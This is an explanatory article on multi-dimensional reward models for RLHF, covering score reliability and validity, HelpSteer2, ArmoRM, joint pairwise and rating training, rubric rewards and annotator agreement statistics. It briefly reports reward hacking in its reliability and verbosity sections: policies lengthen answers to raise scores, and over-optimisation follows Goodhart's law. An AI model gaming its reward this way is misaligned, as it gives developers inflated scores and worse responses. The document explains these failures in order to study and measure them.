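# Multi-dimensional reward models and the reliability of their scores for reinforcement learning

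## Reward models and what makes a score reliable

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to represent how good the response is. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model that can already answer questions learns to give answers people prefer. The language model being trained is called the policy. Most reward models return a single number, but a multi-dimensional reward model returns a list of numbers called a score vector, with one score for each quality (or dimension) its designers care about, such as helpfulness or creativity.

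The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes its three steps. Developers first teach a model the question-and-answer format. They then train a reward model on human comparisons of responses, for which InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they train the policy on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores for its responses.

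### Why a model does the scoring

Some tasks need no reward model, such as maths problems where a short program can check the answer against a key. Training for qualities like clear explanation or a kind tone has to start from human judgement, because no program can check them.

Reinforcement learning produces too many responses for people to score directly. *EduAlign* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained tutoring models for 40 rounds. In each round the policy answered 128 prompts eight times each, which gave 40,960 responses over the whole run, each with three scores. At three minutes per response, a human rater would need about 2,000 hours. The responses also can't be rated in advance, because each round's responses come from a policy that the previous rounds have changed, so every update would have to wait for new ratings. The team did use human raters for the final evaluation, which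 was small enough to be practical, with five annotators and 200 questions.

A reward model lets developers collect judgements once and reuse them, which saves money. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that a typical contract for human preference data costs around $500,000 and that much of the first batches is thrown away. Some developers now skip the collection altogether. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses 75,815 prompts from a well-known set of human preference data but does not train on the human labels. Instead, a publicly available reward model scores all of the policy's outputs.

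The price of all this is that the policy learns from predictions of human judgement, on responses that no human has looked at.

### Learning one score from pairwise choices

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

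P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen over rejected) across the data. A pair that the model orders correctly by two points adds 0.13 to this loss, while the same pair in the wrong order adds 2.13. Lambert explains that developers take an existing language model, attach a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token into one number, and usually go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

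Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. The "chosen" response is just the one the annotator judged better of the two shown, and both may have been wrong. Annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers discarded some of that information by reducing each preference to a win or loss before training the reward model.

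### One step of reinforcement learning

In each training step, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores each one. The training algorithm then converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better each response scored than its comparison group.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, uses the other responses to the same prompt as that group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual formula:

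advantage of response i = (score of i − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose three responses score 2, 3 and 4. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 0.82, so the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. (Dividing by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation would give −1, 0 and +1; *OR Else* (2026) notes that this choice affects the estimate.) The update makes the third response more likely and the first less likely, and the second contributes nothing to it. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a weak sentence in a good answer also becomes more likely.

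Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between scores, so scores of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 produce exactly the same advantages as 2, 3 and 4. Even if the gap between 3.9 and 4.1 is only measurement error, it affects the policy as much as the gap between 2 and 4 would. Lambert describes a related bias across prompts, in which questions whose scores barely vary get larger advantages. Some researchers have proposed dropping the standard deviation for this reason, though that has drawbacks of its own. When all the scores are equal, there is nothing to learn from them, and Song and colleagues, who use a variant of the method, set the advantage to zero.

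Two mechanisms limit how far the policy moves. The first works within a round and is a clip that GRPO inherits from an older algorithm, PPO. It applies to the ratio between a response's new probability and its probability when the policy wrote it. The *EduAlign* runs set the clip at 0.2, so GRPO stops reinforcing a response with a positive advantage once it has become 20% more likely.

The other brake works across the whole run. The KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler) charges the policy for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model it started as. The policy is then maximising

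average score − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where KL is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of the log-probability the policy gives them minus the log-probability the reference gives them. If the policy has come to write certain responses twice as often as its starting point would, each of those adds log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty is there because the starting model already has abilities worth keeping, and because the reward model learned from text that resembled that model's output more than it resembles whatever the policy may turn into. A larger β keeps the policy closer to home. *EduAlign* used 0.001, and Lambert reports that many recent projects on reasoning models switch the penalty off entirely, which leaves more resting on the scores.

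A reward model can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This tests the reward model with little compute, since a poor one will pick poor responses. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring responses. As a control, Lambert suggests fine-tuning a second copy of the policy on responses picked at random, which more studies could do. If the policy trained on the reward model's picks does no better than the one trained on random picks, the scores are contributing nothing useful on those prompts.

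### What one number hides

Suppose a ten-year-old asks a tutoring system why one third is more than one quarter, when four is more than three. Answer A explains that 1/n is strictly decreasing for positive n, which is accurate but useless to the child. Answer B compares sharing a cake among three friends with sharing it among four, but omits that the slices must be equal.

Song and colleagues define three dimensions for cases like this, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Helpfulness covers honest, grounded and responsible guidance. Personalisation is adaptation to the learner's stated needs and context, which for a young child includes suitable language. Creativity covers relevant new perspectives and varied approaches that the pupil can act on. A rater might fill in the score vectors like this (the numbers are invented for illustration):

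| Answer | Helpfulness | Personalisation | Creativity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: decreasing function | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B: sharing a cake | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The two answers have the same mean score, so GRPO would treat them as equally good. Both would appear in the training log as a 3, with no sign that the pupil couldn't follow one answer and that the other took a shortcut in the maths. A reward model trained on pairwise choices has the same problem, but it is harder to see. If the people who made the comparisons cared mostly about accuracy, Answer A wins, and the policy learns both to be accurate and to give explanations children can't follow, because the winning answer did both.

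According to Lambert, a single preference score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the effects of the annotators' psychology and culture and the interface in which they made their choices. A score vector at least records a 5 on one dimension and a 1 on another separately. A developer can then see, for example, that personalisation is lagging, or give it more weight.

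All of that depends on the second column measuring fit to the pupil. A reward model can output three scores that in effect all measure the same thing, or that measure something none of the column headings describes.

### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if the same response gets the same score when it is graded again, and valid if it reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Both terms come from psychological testing, which also provides a way to quantify reliability. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences in quality. At 0.7, the conventional minimum, the other 30% of the variation is measurement error.

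Reliability in the narrow sense, giving the same text the same score every time, is easy for reward models to achieve. A fixed model that computes its score in one pass, without random sampling, does this even when the score is bad. Harder tests measure whether the score stays the same when something that shouldn't matter changes, such as the wording of the scoring instructions or the layout of the response.

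Even a perfect result on those tests would not establish validity. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly stable but useless. They require a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality being judged unchanged, and to change its verdict when a small edit alters that quality. They also prove that how often a judge meets one condition puts no limit on how often it meets the other. A judge that always returns the same verdict scores 100% on the first condition and 0% on the second, and one that changes its verdict at every edit does the reverse, so an average of the two rates cannot tell these useless judges apart.

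Chen and colleagues found a large gap between stability and sensitivity when they tested seven LLM judges (language models prompted to assess text) on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. When the judges were compared at a similar level of stability, their verdicts stayed the same in 94.5% of the cases where they should have, but changed in only 31.9% of the cases where they should have changed. The judges missed most of the edits that removed a hedge or made a claim more emphatic. The percentages may well be different elsewhere, including for reward models for tutoring, but a developer who has only checked that scores are stable has no grounds to assume that they are also sensitive.

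For training, invalidity is probably a worse fault than random error. Random error pushes the policy in different directions on different groups of responses, so much of it should cancel out over tens of thousands of responses, whereas a systematic error pushes the same way every time. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models trained at several sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, by running the same reinforcement learning recipe with each. With the smallest, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers; with the largest, length stayed much more stable. The smallest model's scores may have been perfectly repeatable, but they partly measured length. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) connects failures of this sort to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training past the point where a higher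 score still means a better response is called over-optimisation.

### Comparing scores with human labels

Researchers usually check the validity of a reward model's scores by correlating them with held-out labels, which are human ratings of the same responses that were not used in training. Three correlation coefficients are common, and all range from −1 to 1. Pearson's measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. Spearman's is Pearson's computed on ranks, so it measures how similarly the two sets of scores order the responses, regardless of spacing. Kendall's compares every pair of responses and, when there are no ties, equals the share of pairs that the model and the humans order the same way minus the share they order oppositely.

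Song and colleagues report Pearson and Spearman correlations with expert labels on 500 question-and-answer pairs for their tutoring reward model, Edu-RM (HPC-RM in an earlier version of the paper). These correlations are informative, but they can mislead about training because GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt. Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each. Experts score the first pair 4 and 5 and the second pair 1 and 2, while the reward model scores them 5 and 4, and 2 and 1. Over the four responses, Pearson's correlation is 0.8, Spearman's 0.6 and Kendall's 0.33. The model correctly scores the first prompt's responses above the second's, but it reverses the order within each prompt, so every update would reinforce the worse response.

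Chen and colleagues found that predictors given only the surface form of the responses could reproduce between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public sets, where guessing between two responses would reproduce about half. The figure was 67.4% for the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark for chat models. Part of a reward model's agreement with such labels could therefore come from the same surface features.

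Developers want a better policy, and a reward model's agreement with labelled examples is only an indirect measure of that. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Any check developers run before training uses existing responses, but during training the policy produces new ones and shifts towards whatever scores well.

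## How a model is trained to score several qualities

Giving a reward model's final layer several outputs instead of one is easy, but each output has to learn from labels for the quality it scores, and these are much scarcer than labels for overall preference. Most designs since 2023 are partly attempts to get around that shortage.

### One output per quality

An early model of this kind came from Nvidia. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes: overall helpfulness, correctness (whether the response contains all the relevant facts and no errors), coherence (whether it is consistent and clear), complexity (how much expertise it would take to write) and verbosity (how much detail it goes into). Complexity and verbosity don't measure quality, since a 4 for verbosity could go to a thorough answer or a rambling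 one.

The follow-up dataset, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2*, produced the reward model that later work builds on and compares itself with. A language model (Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, or Nvidia's own model with 340 billion) reads the prompt and the response. Its internal state at the token that ends the response is a long list of numbers, h. A linear layer then computes five weighted sums of that list, one for each attribute k:

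predicted score k = w_k · h

The weights w_k are all that separates one attribute's score from another's, because all five start from the same h. Training minimises the mean squared error between the predicted scores and the annotators' ratings:

loss = average over the five attributes of (predicted score − rating)²

The data consist of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three people rated every response, and the team kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most. Training goes through the data twice, and the team keeps the version of the model with the lowest error on examples held back from training.

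### A worked example

The cake-sharing answer from the previous section doesn't mention that the slices must be equal. Annotators using the HelpSteer2 scale might give it the scores in the first row below, and a partly trained model might predict those in the second row (all the scores are invented).

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
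| Predicted score | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Squared error | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The squared errors add up to 1.11, so the loss for this response is 0.222. Almost three quarters of it comes from the correctness score, which doesn't reflect the point about equal slices. The next update will mostly push the correctness score down for responses like this one.

To use the scores in training, a developer has to turn them into one number. The HelpSteer2 team used

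0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

and left out complexity and verbosity. They chose these weights because they best separated good responses from bad ones on prompts from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The predicted scores give the cake answer 2.08 + 2.32 + 1.67 = 6.07, while the annotators' ratings would give it 5.35. Nearly all of that excess comes from the one error on correctness.

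Suppose the model also scores the answer about a decreasing function, and predicts 2.4 for helpfulness, 3.8 for correctness, 3.6 for coherence and 2.9 for complexity. The same weights give it a total of 6.22, so it ranks above the cake answer. A developer who is training a tutor for young children might subtract 0.6 × complexity from each total. The cake answer then gets 5.41 and the decreasing function answer gets 4.48, so the policy learns from the opposite ranking even though the reward model hasn't changed.

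### What squared error rewards

When a model trained on squared error can't tell two kinds of response apart, it minimises its loss by predicting their average rating. On some attributes, predicting the average for every response already gives a low error. Coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 average 3.64 out of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.65, so a model that returned 3.64 for every response would have a mean squared error of only 0.42. Always predicting the average helpfulness rating would give an error of 1.61, because the standard deviation there is 1.27. A low loss on coherence is therefore weak evidence that the model can recognise an incoherent response.

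The spread of the ratings also affects what the model learns. Helpfulness and correctness account for about two thirds of the total variance of the five attributes, so they offer the most error to remove. They therefore probably have the most influence on training and on which version of the model the team keeps. Anyone who adapts this design to personalisation or creativity should compare each attribute's error with the error from always guessing that attribute's average.

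Wang and colleagues train their model to predict verbosity even though their total score leaves it out. A model that learns only from preferences may treat length as a sign of quality, since longer responses tend to be more helpful. They argue that predicting verbosity separately can help the model learn to distinguish length from quality. This is plausible, but a separate verbosity score doesn't by itself stop length from influencing the helpfulness score.

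### Ratings compared with choices

The HelpSteer2 model is trained by regression on absolute ratings, so a score of 4 is the top of the scale on every prompt. The Bradley-Terry model is trained on choices between two responses. Its scores have no fixed zero, and the offset can differ from prompt to prompt, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 2 on another.

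The offset matters to a developer who wants to discard every response below some threshold. It matters less for GRPO, which removes it by subtracting the group's mean. This is also true when the reward is a weighted sum of several scores, because the subtraction removes each dimension's offset.

For a long time, researchers could not tell which kind of data trains the better model, because the available datasets had different prompts, responses and annotators. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) made a fair comparison possible by releasing both kinds for the same responses. Each annotator first rated the two responses on the five attributes, then judged one to be slightly better, better or much better than the other. Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid.

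The two kinds of judgement mostly agreed. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But when both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record many differences that people can see when comparing two responses side by side.

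The team also tried three versions of the pairwise loss. The ordinary one ignores how strong a preference is. Another requires the chosen response to lead by a margin m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The third, which they introduced, multiplies the ordinary loss by m:

scaled loss = −m × log P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose annotators marked one response in a pair "much better", and the model scores it two points higher than the other. The ordinary loss is 0.13. The margin loss is 1.31, because the lead is smaller than the required three points. The scaled loss is 0.38, three times the ordinary loss, so a strong preference counts as much as three weak ones. Scaling does this without assuming how many points "much better" should be worth.

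On RewardBench, pairwise training with the scaled loss scored about the same as regression on helpfulness ratings, and the other two versions did slightly worse. Training on helpfulness ratings first and then on preferences gave the best result. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the annotations, which seems right for this dataset. They also found that a model trained on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher than one trained on all five attributes. This counts against multi-dimensional training only if the developer just needs to pick the better response overall.

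### Choices on each dimension

The preferences in that comparison were overall preferences. A developer could instead ask annotators which response is more creative, which is better adapted to the pupil, and so on, and train one pairwise output for each question:

loss = sum over dimensions k of −log P_k(chosen on k over rejected on k)

The chosen response can differ for each quality k. *HelpSteer2-Preference* doesn't test this, so arguments for or against it rely on reasoning.

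The main advantage of training on choices between responses is finer distinctions, for the reason the 45.5% figure shows. Choices would suit a quality like creativity, where people may find it hard to say what separates a 2 from a 3. They would also be closer to the comparisons that GRPO makes.

One drawback of any pairwise choice is that the winner may still be poor. If two answers are equally dull except for a joke in one of them, that one wins on creativity, and a developer can't learn from the resulting score that the policy's answers are dull in general.

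The other problem is that when the developer adds up the scores, qualities that annotators agree about more count for more. In a Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other. If 95% of annotators prefer response A for its tone, the gap on tone is 2.94. If 60% prefer response B for its creativity, the gap on creativity is 0.41. With equal weights, tone counts about seven times as much as creativity in this comparison. Ratings on a fixed scale limit this problem, since no two responses can be more than four points apart. Pairwise training sets no such limit. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the best model's scores for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

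Nvidia later collected overall preferences between responses, without scores for separate attributes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Many of the annotators were specialists, with degrees in science subjects or experience as software engineers. They recorded how strongly they preferred one response and explained why in one or two sentences. The team's conventional reward models, which use the scaled loss, again return a single number. Nvidia therefore no longer trains its general-purpose reward models the way it trained its five-attribute model of 2024, though other groups have kept extending that model.

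### Why attribute labels are scarce

Part of the reason is arithmetic. To score two responses on five attributes, an annotator makes ten judgements, where an overall preference takes one. Ratings look better when there are many responses to each prompt. Wang and colleagues argued in 2023 that ratings scale better than comparisons, because the work grows in proportion to the number of responses while the number of possible pairs grows with its square. With four responses there are six pairs to compare and only four responses to rate. But if each of the five scores counts as a judgement, there are 20 of them, and the two methods only break even at 11 responses. (This overstates the difference in time, since much of the work is reading the response, and an annotator needs to do that only once for all five scores.)

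Quality control multiplies the annotation work. With three annotators for each response, the final HelpSteer2 dataset uses about 320,000 scores, and its makers and their contractor discarded roughly half of the annotations they collected. Each attribute also needs a definition and a description of every level on its scale, which annotators have to learn. For the first HelpSteer dataset, candidates took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Even so, annotators agreed much less about some attributes than about others.

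Preference pairs are also easier to reuse. A developer can turn two ratings into a preference by taking the higher one, but can't recover five ratings from a preference. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that the conversion loses information, since a pair rated 1 and 5 becomes identical to a pair rated 2 and 3. Pairs from different sources measure roughly the same thing, so a developer can combine them, whereas a creativity rating from one project and a coherence rating from another can't train the same output.

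A strong language model can rate attributes far more cheaply than human raters can. UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, contains about 240,000 responses that OpenAI's GPT-4 rated for qualities such as honesty and truthfulness. The HelpSteer team avoided such labels because it didn't trust them without human checks and because OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its output to develop competing models. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice as one between low-quality machine labels and human labels that are hard to collect in large numbers.

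### Pooling labels from many datasets

Wang, Xiong and colleagues dealt with the shortage by training their reward model, ArmoRM, on a combination of eight datasets that measure different qualities. ArmoRM has 19 objectives, including the five from HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback, five for computer code and one for safety. The team rescaled all the ratings to a range of 0 to 1, and counted "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0.

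Most responses have ratings on only a few of the 19 objectives, so the loss includes only the objectives that were rated. ArmoRM keeps similar objectives separate. For example, it learned one helpfulness score from HelpSteer's human annotators and another from GPT-4, because the annotators and GPT-4 followed different instructions.

Training the scores takes very little computing power. The team started with an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on pairwise preferences and froze its weights. They ran every rated response through it once, saved the internal state at the last token, and fitted a linear regression from that state to the ratings on a CPU. A small team could add a creativity score in the same way. But a linear regression can only use what the frozen model already represents. If the model never learned to represent whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old, because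 the preferences it was trained on didn't depend on that, the regression can't recover that information.

The team then found that most of the objectives were highly correlated with verbosity. They corrected each score i by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

corrected score i = score i − λ_i × verbosity score

Each λ_i was chosen so that the corrected score has zero Spearman correlation with verbosity on the responses in UltraFeedback. (With Pearson's correlation, λ_i would be the covariance of the score and verbosity divided by the variance of verbosity.) If λ_i were 0.4, a helpfulness score of 0.8 would drop to 0.6 for a response with a verbosity score of 0.5.

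This removes the correlation on average over one set of responses. The same λ applies to every prompt, so a proof that needs two pages is penalized as much as two pages of padding. A policy in training will eventually write responses unlike those in UltraFeedback, and the correlation may not be zero for those responses.

To combine the scores, ArmoRM uses a small neural network called a gate. It reads only the prompt and returns 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1:

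total = sum over i of weight i (prompt) × corrected score i

The gate can give safety a large weight on a prompt that invites a dangerous answer, and favour the scores related to helpfulness on a maths problem. It is trained on about a million preference pairs, with everything else frozen. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a scaling factor β, which starts at 100 to compensate for the small range of the scores. At that value, a difference of 0.02 between two scores becomes a difference of 2.

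The gate doesn't take the response as input, so a policy can't change the weights by writing differently. But the gate learns its weights from overall preferences, so they reflect what annotators in those datasets cared about. None of the 19 objectives measures creativity or fit to a learner, so the gate can't give weight to either, even on a tutoring prompt where they would help the pupil.

### Training on pairs and ratings together

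ArmoRM learns its 19 scores and its gate in separate stages. Zhang and colleagues train both kinds of output at once, in a model they call SMORM. The underlying language model feeds two linear layers. One returns a single preference score and learns from pairs, and the other returns the attribute scores and learns from ratings. The loss is the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss and the squared error:

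loss = average over pairs of −log P(chosen over rejected) + average over rated responses of the squared error on the attributes

The preference pairs and the ratings can come from different prompts and responses, so a developer can combine a small set of ratings with a much larger set of pairs. One version of SMORM used about 20,000 rated responses and 80,000 pairs, and had the same average score on RewardBench as ArmoRM, which used about 585,000 rated responses and a million pairs.

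Both losses adjust the same internal state. The pairs are meant to teach the model to separate good responses from bad ones, which should improve the attribute scores. The ratings are meant to make it represent particular qualities, which should make the preference score harder to exploit. After training, a developer can use the preference score alone, the mean of the attribute scores, or the average of both. With HelpSteer2's attributes, the plain mean is flawed because it includes verbosity and complexity, and so rewards length.

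A theorem in the paper offers a reason why the preference score alone might be enough. It assumes that

- the numbers in the internal state stay within some fixed bound;
- the training examples vary in every direction of that state, so that the best weights are unique;
- taken together, the attribute ratings don't tend to fall as the preference score rises;
- both outputs have reached the best weights for their data.

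It then claims that there are constants c and ε such that, for every response,

mean attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

A high preference score guarantees a minimum mean attribute score. If c were 0.5 and ε were 1, a response with a preference score of 6 would have a mean attribute score of at least 2.

The guarantee covers only the average, so one attribute can be at zero if the others make up for it. It also applies to the scores the model predicts, which may differ from those a human would give. The theorem as stated puts no limit on the size of ε. If the internal state is bounded, so are both scores, and the inequality then holds for any two linear outputs once ε is large enough. The theorem's usefulness to a developer therefore depends on how small ε is in a real model.

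The experiments are better evidence. In all four of the paper's main comparisons, the attribute scores picked the preferred response more accurately after joint training than after training on ratings alone. The preference score also remained more reliable than several alternatives when the team optimised a policy against it. In another test, the pairs came from the ratings, so they contained no new human judgements. The attribute scores' accuracy on RewardBench still rose by 5.5 percentage points, but from 51.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

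These benchmarks only check whether the better response has the higher mean attribute score. Joint training could improve the benchmark result by pulling every attribute score towards overall quality, which would make the separate scores less useful. A developer who wants separate scores should check each attribute against its own held-out labels, before and after adding the pairs.

### Scores that a language model writes

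A fourth design has a language model write its scores as text instead of producing them through a numerical output layer. The developer gives the model the prompt, the response and a written description of each quality. The model writes a critique and then its scores, which a short program extracts. The simplest version is an ordinary LLM judge and needs no training data. To add a dimension, the developer adds a paragraph to the instructions.

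A developer can also train the model to judge better by having it critique and score both responses in a preference pair, then reinforcing the critiques that lead it to score the preferred response higher. This training needs only preference pairs, but the model can then apply criteria for which nobody has collected ratings.

Wang and colleagues trained such a generative reward model on the HelpSteer3 comparisons, using a reinforcement learning method similar to one from DeepSeek. They first tried to train the 70-billion-parameter model that they used for their conventional reward models, which didn't work, and then succeeded with a model that already reasoned before answering. The trained model was somewhat more accurate than their best conventional models on two benchmarks, and averaging its scores from 32 separate critiques improved its accuracy further.

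Averaging helps because the scores differ from one critique to the next. A generative reward model that samples its text can give the same response a 3 on one run and a 4 on another, whereas a regression model gives it the same score each time. The generative model therefore has a problem with reliability, in the narrow sense of consistency, as well as with validity. The critique makes mistakes easier to spot, because a reader can see, for example, that the model overlooked the unequal slices. But a persuasive critique may not be the real reason for the score.

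The main obstacle is the amount of computation critiques require. A conventional reward model needs about as much computation as generating one token, while a critique can be hundreds of tokens long. The team estimated that a single score takes more than 100 times as much computation with a critique, and using 32 critiques multiplies that by 32. For the 40,960 responses in the *EduAlign* run, even one critique each would take as much computation as about four million conventional scores. In 2025, the team considered this approach much less practical for reinforcement learning than for small evaluations.

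### Rubrics for individual prompts

Developers have nevertheless used written criteria as rewards in 2025 and 2026, and have made them more specific. Instead of asking about creativity or helpfulness in general, they give each prompt its own rubric, a list of things that a good response to that prompt should do. A language model checks each item, and the reward is usually some weighted share of the items that the response satisfies:

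reward = sum of the weights of the satisfied items / sum of all the weights

For the question about one third and one quarter, a teacher might write four items: the answer says one third is larger (weight 3), says the parts must be equal (3), uses an example a ten-year-old knows (2), and avoids algebra (1). The cake answer satisfies all but the second, so its reward is 6/9, or 0.67. The decreasing-function answer satisfies only the first, so its reward is 3/9, or 0.33.

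A rubric can catch errors that a general score for correctness misses. In the worked example, the regression model gave the cake answer 2.9 for correctness instead of 2 because it overlooked one omission. The rubric lists that omission, so the judge only has to look for it. Rubrics also extend reinforcement learning to questions that have no single right answer but do have features an expert can list in advance.

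This method needs a written rubric for every training prompt instead of labels. If a language model writes the rubrics, the reward will omit whatever that model overlooks. The policy has no incentive to do well on qualities the rubric leaves out, so an answer could satisfy all four items above and still be patronising. The checks can also be wrong, as Chen and colleagues' judges often were on a similarly narrow question.

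Rubrics are harder to validate than fixed dimensions. A developer can check a creativity score by calculating its correlation with held-out labels. But a rubric item about equal slices applies to one prompt, so there may be only a handful of responses on which to test it. The developer can still measure how often the judge and a human agree about whether a response satisfies an item, pooled over all the prompts. This agreement rate provides little evidence about whether the items were the right ones. To test that, the developer could, for example, have teachers rank whole responses without seeing the rubric and check whether the rewards give the same order.

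## Studies of annotators' agreement on each quality

A reward model learns to score each quality from people's labels, so a developer needs to know how much those labels depend on who gave them. The usual check is to have several people score the same responses on the same quality and measure how closely their scores match.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of responses to which two raters give the same score. It misleads when most responses get the same score, because two people who hand out that score without reading anything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

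κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the two raters would match if each assigned scores at random while keeping their own mix of scores. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Suppose two raters score 100 answers for coherence on a scale from 0 to 2 (the numbers are invented):

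| | Rater B: 0 | Rater B: 1 | Rater B: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rater A: 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rater A: 2 | 1 | 3 | 90 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 answers. But each rater scores 94 answers as 2, four as 1 and two as 0, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.04² + 0.02² = 0.886. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.886) / (1 − 0.886), or 0.30. If both raters had spread their scores evenly over the three values, chance agreement would have been one third, and the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

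Ordinary kappa treats a 0 against a 2 as no worse than a 1 against a 2. The quadratic weighted version counts each disagreement by its squared size:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Six answers in the table have scores one point apart and two have scores two points apart, so the average squared difference is (6 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 100 = 0.14. The average expected by chance is 0.227, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.14 / 0.227 = 0.38. If the two larger differences were also one point, ordinary kappa would stay at 0.30 but weighted kappa would rise to 0.53.

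Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters at a time, corrected for chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and ordered or numerical scales. Researchers tend to use it when several people rate every item. Fleiss' kappa is another measure for more than two raters.

### The HelpSteer2 agreement table

Wang and colleagues hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through the contractor Scale AI to rate responses for HelpSteer2. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which made it easier to score them relative to each other. Three annotators first rated each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it, and the team then kept the three sets of scores that were closest to each other.

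Scale AI had at least two people review each annotation, and it dropped annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. As a last step, the team removed any prompt where the remaining helpfulness scores for either response were still more than two points apart, which cost about 10% of the samples. These steps explain why only about half of the annotations survived. The team reports quadratic weighted kappa at three stages:

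| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Agreement on coherence ended at little more than half the figure for helpfulness. Nearly all the responses were coherent, as in the invented example, so the low figure doesn't mean that the annotators were careless. A rough calculation from the spread of the published scores puts the typical difference between two annotators at under one point for both attributes. Helpfulness varied about twice as much from response to response, so a difference of that size obscured less of the variation. Whatever the reason for the low agreement, the coherence labels give a reward model little information about which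 of two responses is more coherent.

Averaging several annotators makes up for some of this. Quadratic weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation between two raters, so a standard formula from psychological testing gives the approximate reliability of the average of n raters:

reliability of the average = nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ)

With the final kappas, the average of three annotators' ratings has a reliability of 0.92 for helpfulness and 0.69 for coherence, which is just below the conventional minimum of 0.7. With the initial kappa of 0.169, the reliability for coherence would have been only 0.38.

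### Better rating or better selection

These reliabilities are probably too high, because the final kappas come from labels that the team had selected for agreement. In an extreme case, if three raters flip coins to label each response good or bad, at least two of them will always agree. A developer who keeps two matching labels for each response will then get a kappa of 1, even though the labels contain no information about the responses.

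The HelpSteer2 rule is far milder. If every response had either three or five annotators, the average of 3.41 implies that only about a fifth had five, and the rule removed no annotators from the rest. But the responses with five annotators were the most disputed, and removing dissenting annotators also raises agreement.

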